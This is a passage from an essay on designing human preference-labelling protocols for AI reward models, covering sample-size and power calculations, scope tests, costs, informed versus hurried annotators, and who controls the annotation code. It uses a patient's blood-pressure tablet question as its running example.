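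For the wording test, suppose that about half of the annotators choose the reply with the warning. With 5,000 labels under each wording, the smallest shift that the project has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level is:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 / 5,000) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

Both calculations treat every label as independent. In practice, one annotator may favour warnings throughout, so her hundredth label adds less information than the first label from someone new. If m is the number of labels per person and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between people, both margins grow by a factor of:

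√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With an illustrative ρ of 0.05, the results are:

| Annotators | Comparisons each | Detectable shift between wordings | Repeats per person | Margin on a 20% reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.8 points | 1, for 500 people | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.4 points | 1, for 500 people | 3.5 points |
| 500 | 20 | 3.9 points | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 6.8 points | 5 | 3.8 points |

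A project with 100 annotators could easily miss a five-point effect that a project with 500 would probably find with the same total number of labels. Recruiting and training more people costs money, but past a certain point, spending on new annotators improves the chance of finding an effect more than spending on extra labels from the same people.

Each topic also has far fewer comparisons than the total. If 1,000 of the comparisons concern blood pressure, with 500 under each wording, the smallest detectable shift is about nine points even when every label is independent. The developer can therefore make a fairly precise claim about medicines in general but only a rough one about blood pressure tablets.

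Before collecting any labels, the developer should decide how large a shift would matter. Suppose the threshold is five percentage points and the project has 500 annotators. If 62% choose the reply with the warning under one wording and 60% under the other, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so pooling the labels is reasonable. If the shares are 62% and 52%, the wording clearly matters, and the developer should keep the two sets apart and interview annotators about how they understood each question, because an average would represent neither set.

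If 15% of annotators use the "no preference" buttons, such as "neither is acceptable", dropping their answers raises the smallest detectable shift only slightly, from 2.8 to 3.0 points. But if one wording makes people more willing to say "neither is acceptable", dropping those answers would hide part of its effect. The developer should therefore compare how often annotators press each button, not just the share of wins.

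### Testing sensitivity and publishing the instrument

A scope test for the tablets pair would vary the danger and keep the tone the same. In the mildest version, answer A doesn't mention that the tablets can cause slight dizziness. In the original, it omits the danger of stopping suddenly. In the worst, it tells the man to stop tonight. If annotators care about his health, fewer of them should choose A as the danger increases. With 500 independent labels for each version, the test would probably detect a drop of nine percentage points.

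If the share choosing A stays at 60% in every version, annotators are probably judging something other than danger, and the developer has good reason to revise the screen. If the share is 3% in both the original and the worst version, annotators may already have rejected A, so the share can hardly fall further. Johnston and colleagues likewise warn that there can be valid reasons why answers don't change with scope. Researchers have long used the test in environmental surveys, but they still dispute how to interpret it there.

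The developer should also check whether the winner changes when the analysis leaves out the fastest labels or counts "equally good" as half a win for each reply. The result is easier to defend if it doesn't depend on a single rule for cleaning the data.

Finally, the project publishes both wordings, the screens, the clinicians' notes, the attribute lists and the pilot's findings. It reports the reversal rate and the result under each wording, and stores the screen version with every label. Without the exact screens, nobody else can repeat the test, and a later team at the same company may not know what the labels mean. The polling record is only suggestive evidence that openness also improves quality.

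### The cost

The protocol adds work at every stage. With assumed prices, and a dollar per label as in Lambert's lowest estimate, the additional bill might look like this:

| Addition | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Focus groups | 6 groups of 6 people for 2 hours, at $50 an hour | $3,600 |
| Clinicians' notes | 50 hours at $100 | $5,000 |
| Interviews and pilot | 10 hours at $50, plus 200 labels | $700 |
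| Slower judgements | 30 extra seconds on 10,000 labels, at $20 an hour | $1,700 |
| Repeats | 500 labels | $500 |
| Scope test | 1,500 labels | $1,500 |
| Total | | $13,000 |

This more than doubles the price of 10,000 one-dollar labels, and it excludes pay for the staff who write the questions and analyse the results. The focus groups, interviews and notes cost the same however many labels follow, so the same sum is less than 3% of a $500,000 contract.

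The developer could instead spend the $13,000 on 13,000 more labels. If the labels were independent, the margin of error on an evenly split choice would fall from 1.0 to about 0.65 points. That is a poor use of the money if an untested question has shifted the result by ten points, but a better one if the wording hardly matters. More labels would also let the reward model learn from a wider range of requests, a benefit the margin of error doesn't measure. No experiment has measured how much this whole protocol improves a reward model, so a developer can reasonably refuse to pay for all of it at once.

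Randomising positions, splitting the wordings and storing the screen's version are a good place to start, because they are the cheapest parts and need software changes but no extra labels. The fact notes are the most expensive part, and make most sense for subjects where ignorance is common and mistakes are dangerous.

Finding time to test the instrument may be harder than finding the money. Lambert describes contracts that deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and survey designers can spend longer than that on testing alone. The developer would therefore have to test the instrument before the contract begins and reuse it for similar requests. Testing wordings on an AI model would be faster, but the simulated users in *PRISM-X* favoured the first reply where people favoured the last, so a screen could pass such tests and still mislead human annotators.

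### Slower judgements and real users

A user who asks about his tablets may click a thumbs-up within seconds, without a clinician's note or a list of attributes to consult. An annotator who follows the protocol has both, and judges the answer in a way the user never would. Critics could fairly say that the developer has replaced the preferences of actual users with those of an artificial panel.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose the developer wrote down at the start. If that purpose is to forecast which reply users will rate highly, the objection is right, and the protocol should drop the notes, the attribute list and the slow pace. It can keep the randomised positions, repeats and timing, since they barely change what the annotator sees.

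If the purpose is to learn what informed people would want a patient to receive, annotation is meant to differ from ordinary use, because making the annotator as hurried and uninformed as the user would defeat that purpose.

A company usually needs to know what people prefer both with and without the note. It could add 1,000 comparisons on a plain screen, which would estimate an even split to within about three percentage points if the labels are independent. Suppose 70% choose A there and 40% choose it after reading the note. From that gap, the company could expect many users to dislike a reply they would endorse on reflection. A better solution than training on either result may be to write a reply that is as warm as A and includes B's warning.

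The written purpose also stops the developer from changing its defence of the labels after seeing them.

### Control over the code

Like the 1999 code, the protocol lets its designers influence the result. They select the clinicians, edit the list of attributes and choose which two wordings to test. A company that prefers cautious replies could follow every step and still write a frightening note about the tablets.

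Organisations with a stake in the outcome also help produce codes of practice. NOAA, which appointed the panel that judged the method, was the lead federal trustee in the Exxon Valdez damage assessment. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft SAMR's standard, along with universities and government bodies. CSET notes that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule. A project could therefore have trained annotators, independent reviewers and complete records, and still teach a model to avoid legitimate political criticism.

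As a partial remedy, the NOAA panel wanted both sides in a legal case to approve the critical features of a survey in advance, where possible, and to use arbitration or experiments when they could not agree. For the tablets, a patients' group and a panel of clinicians could approve the note and the questions before labelling starts. If the patients find the note alarming and the clinicians find a softer version misleading, the developer can randomise the two versions to measure the disagreement and publish both results, instead of settling the matter privately.

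This works only if the outsiders can refuse. A company that picks a friendly patients' group, or ignores its objections, only appears to have consent. Publishing the rejected wordings and why they were rejected would make that harder to hide, although a company may resist for commercial reasons.

Even a fair code can become outdated. Researchers never widely adopted the NOAA panel's preference for personal interviews, and the panel wrote before internet surveys became common. Johnston and colleagues complain that many reviewers still judge studies mainly by the panel's 1993 list. An annotation code would probably become outdated faster, so it should set a date for its own revision and allow projects to depart from any step if they explain why and report what happened.
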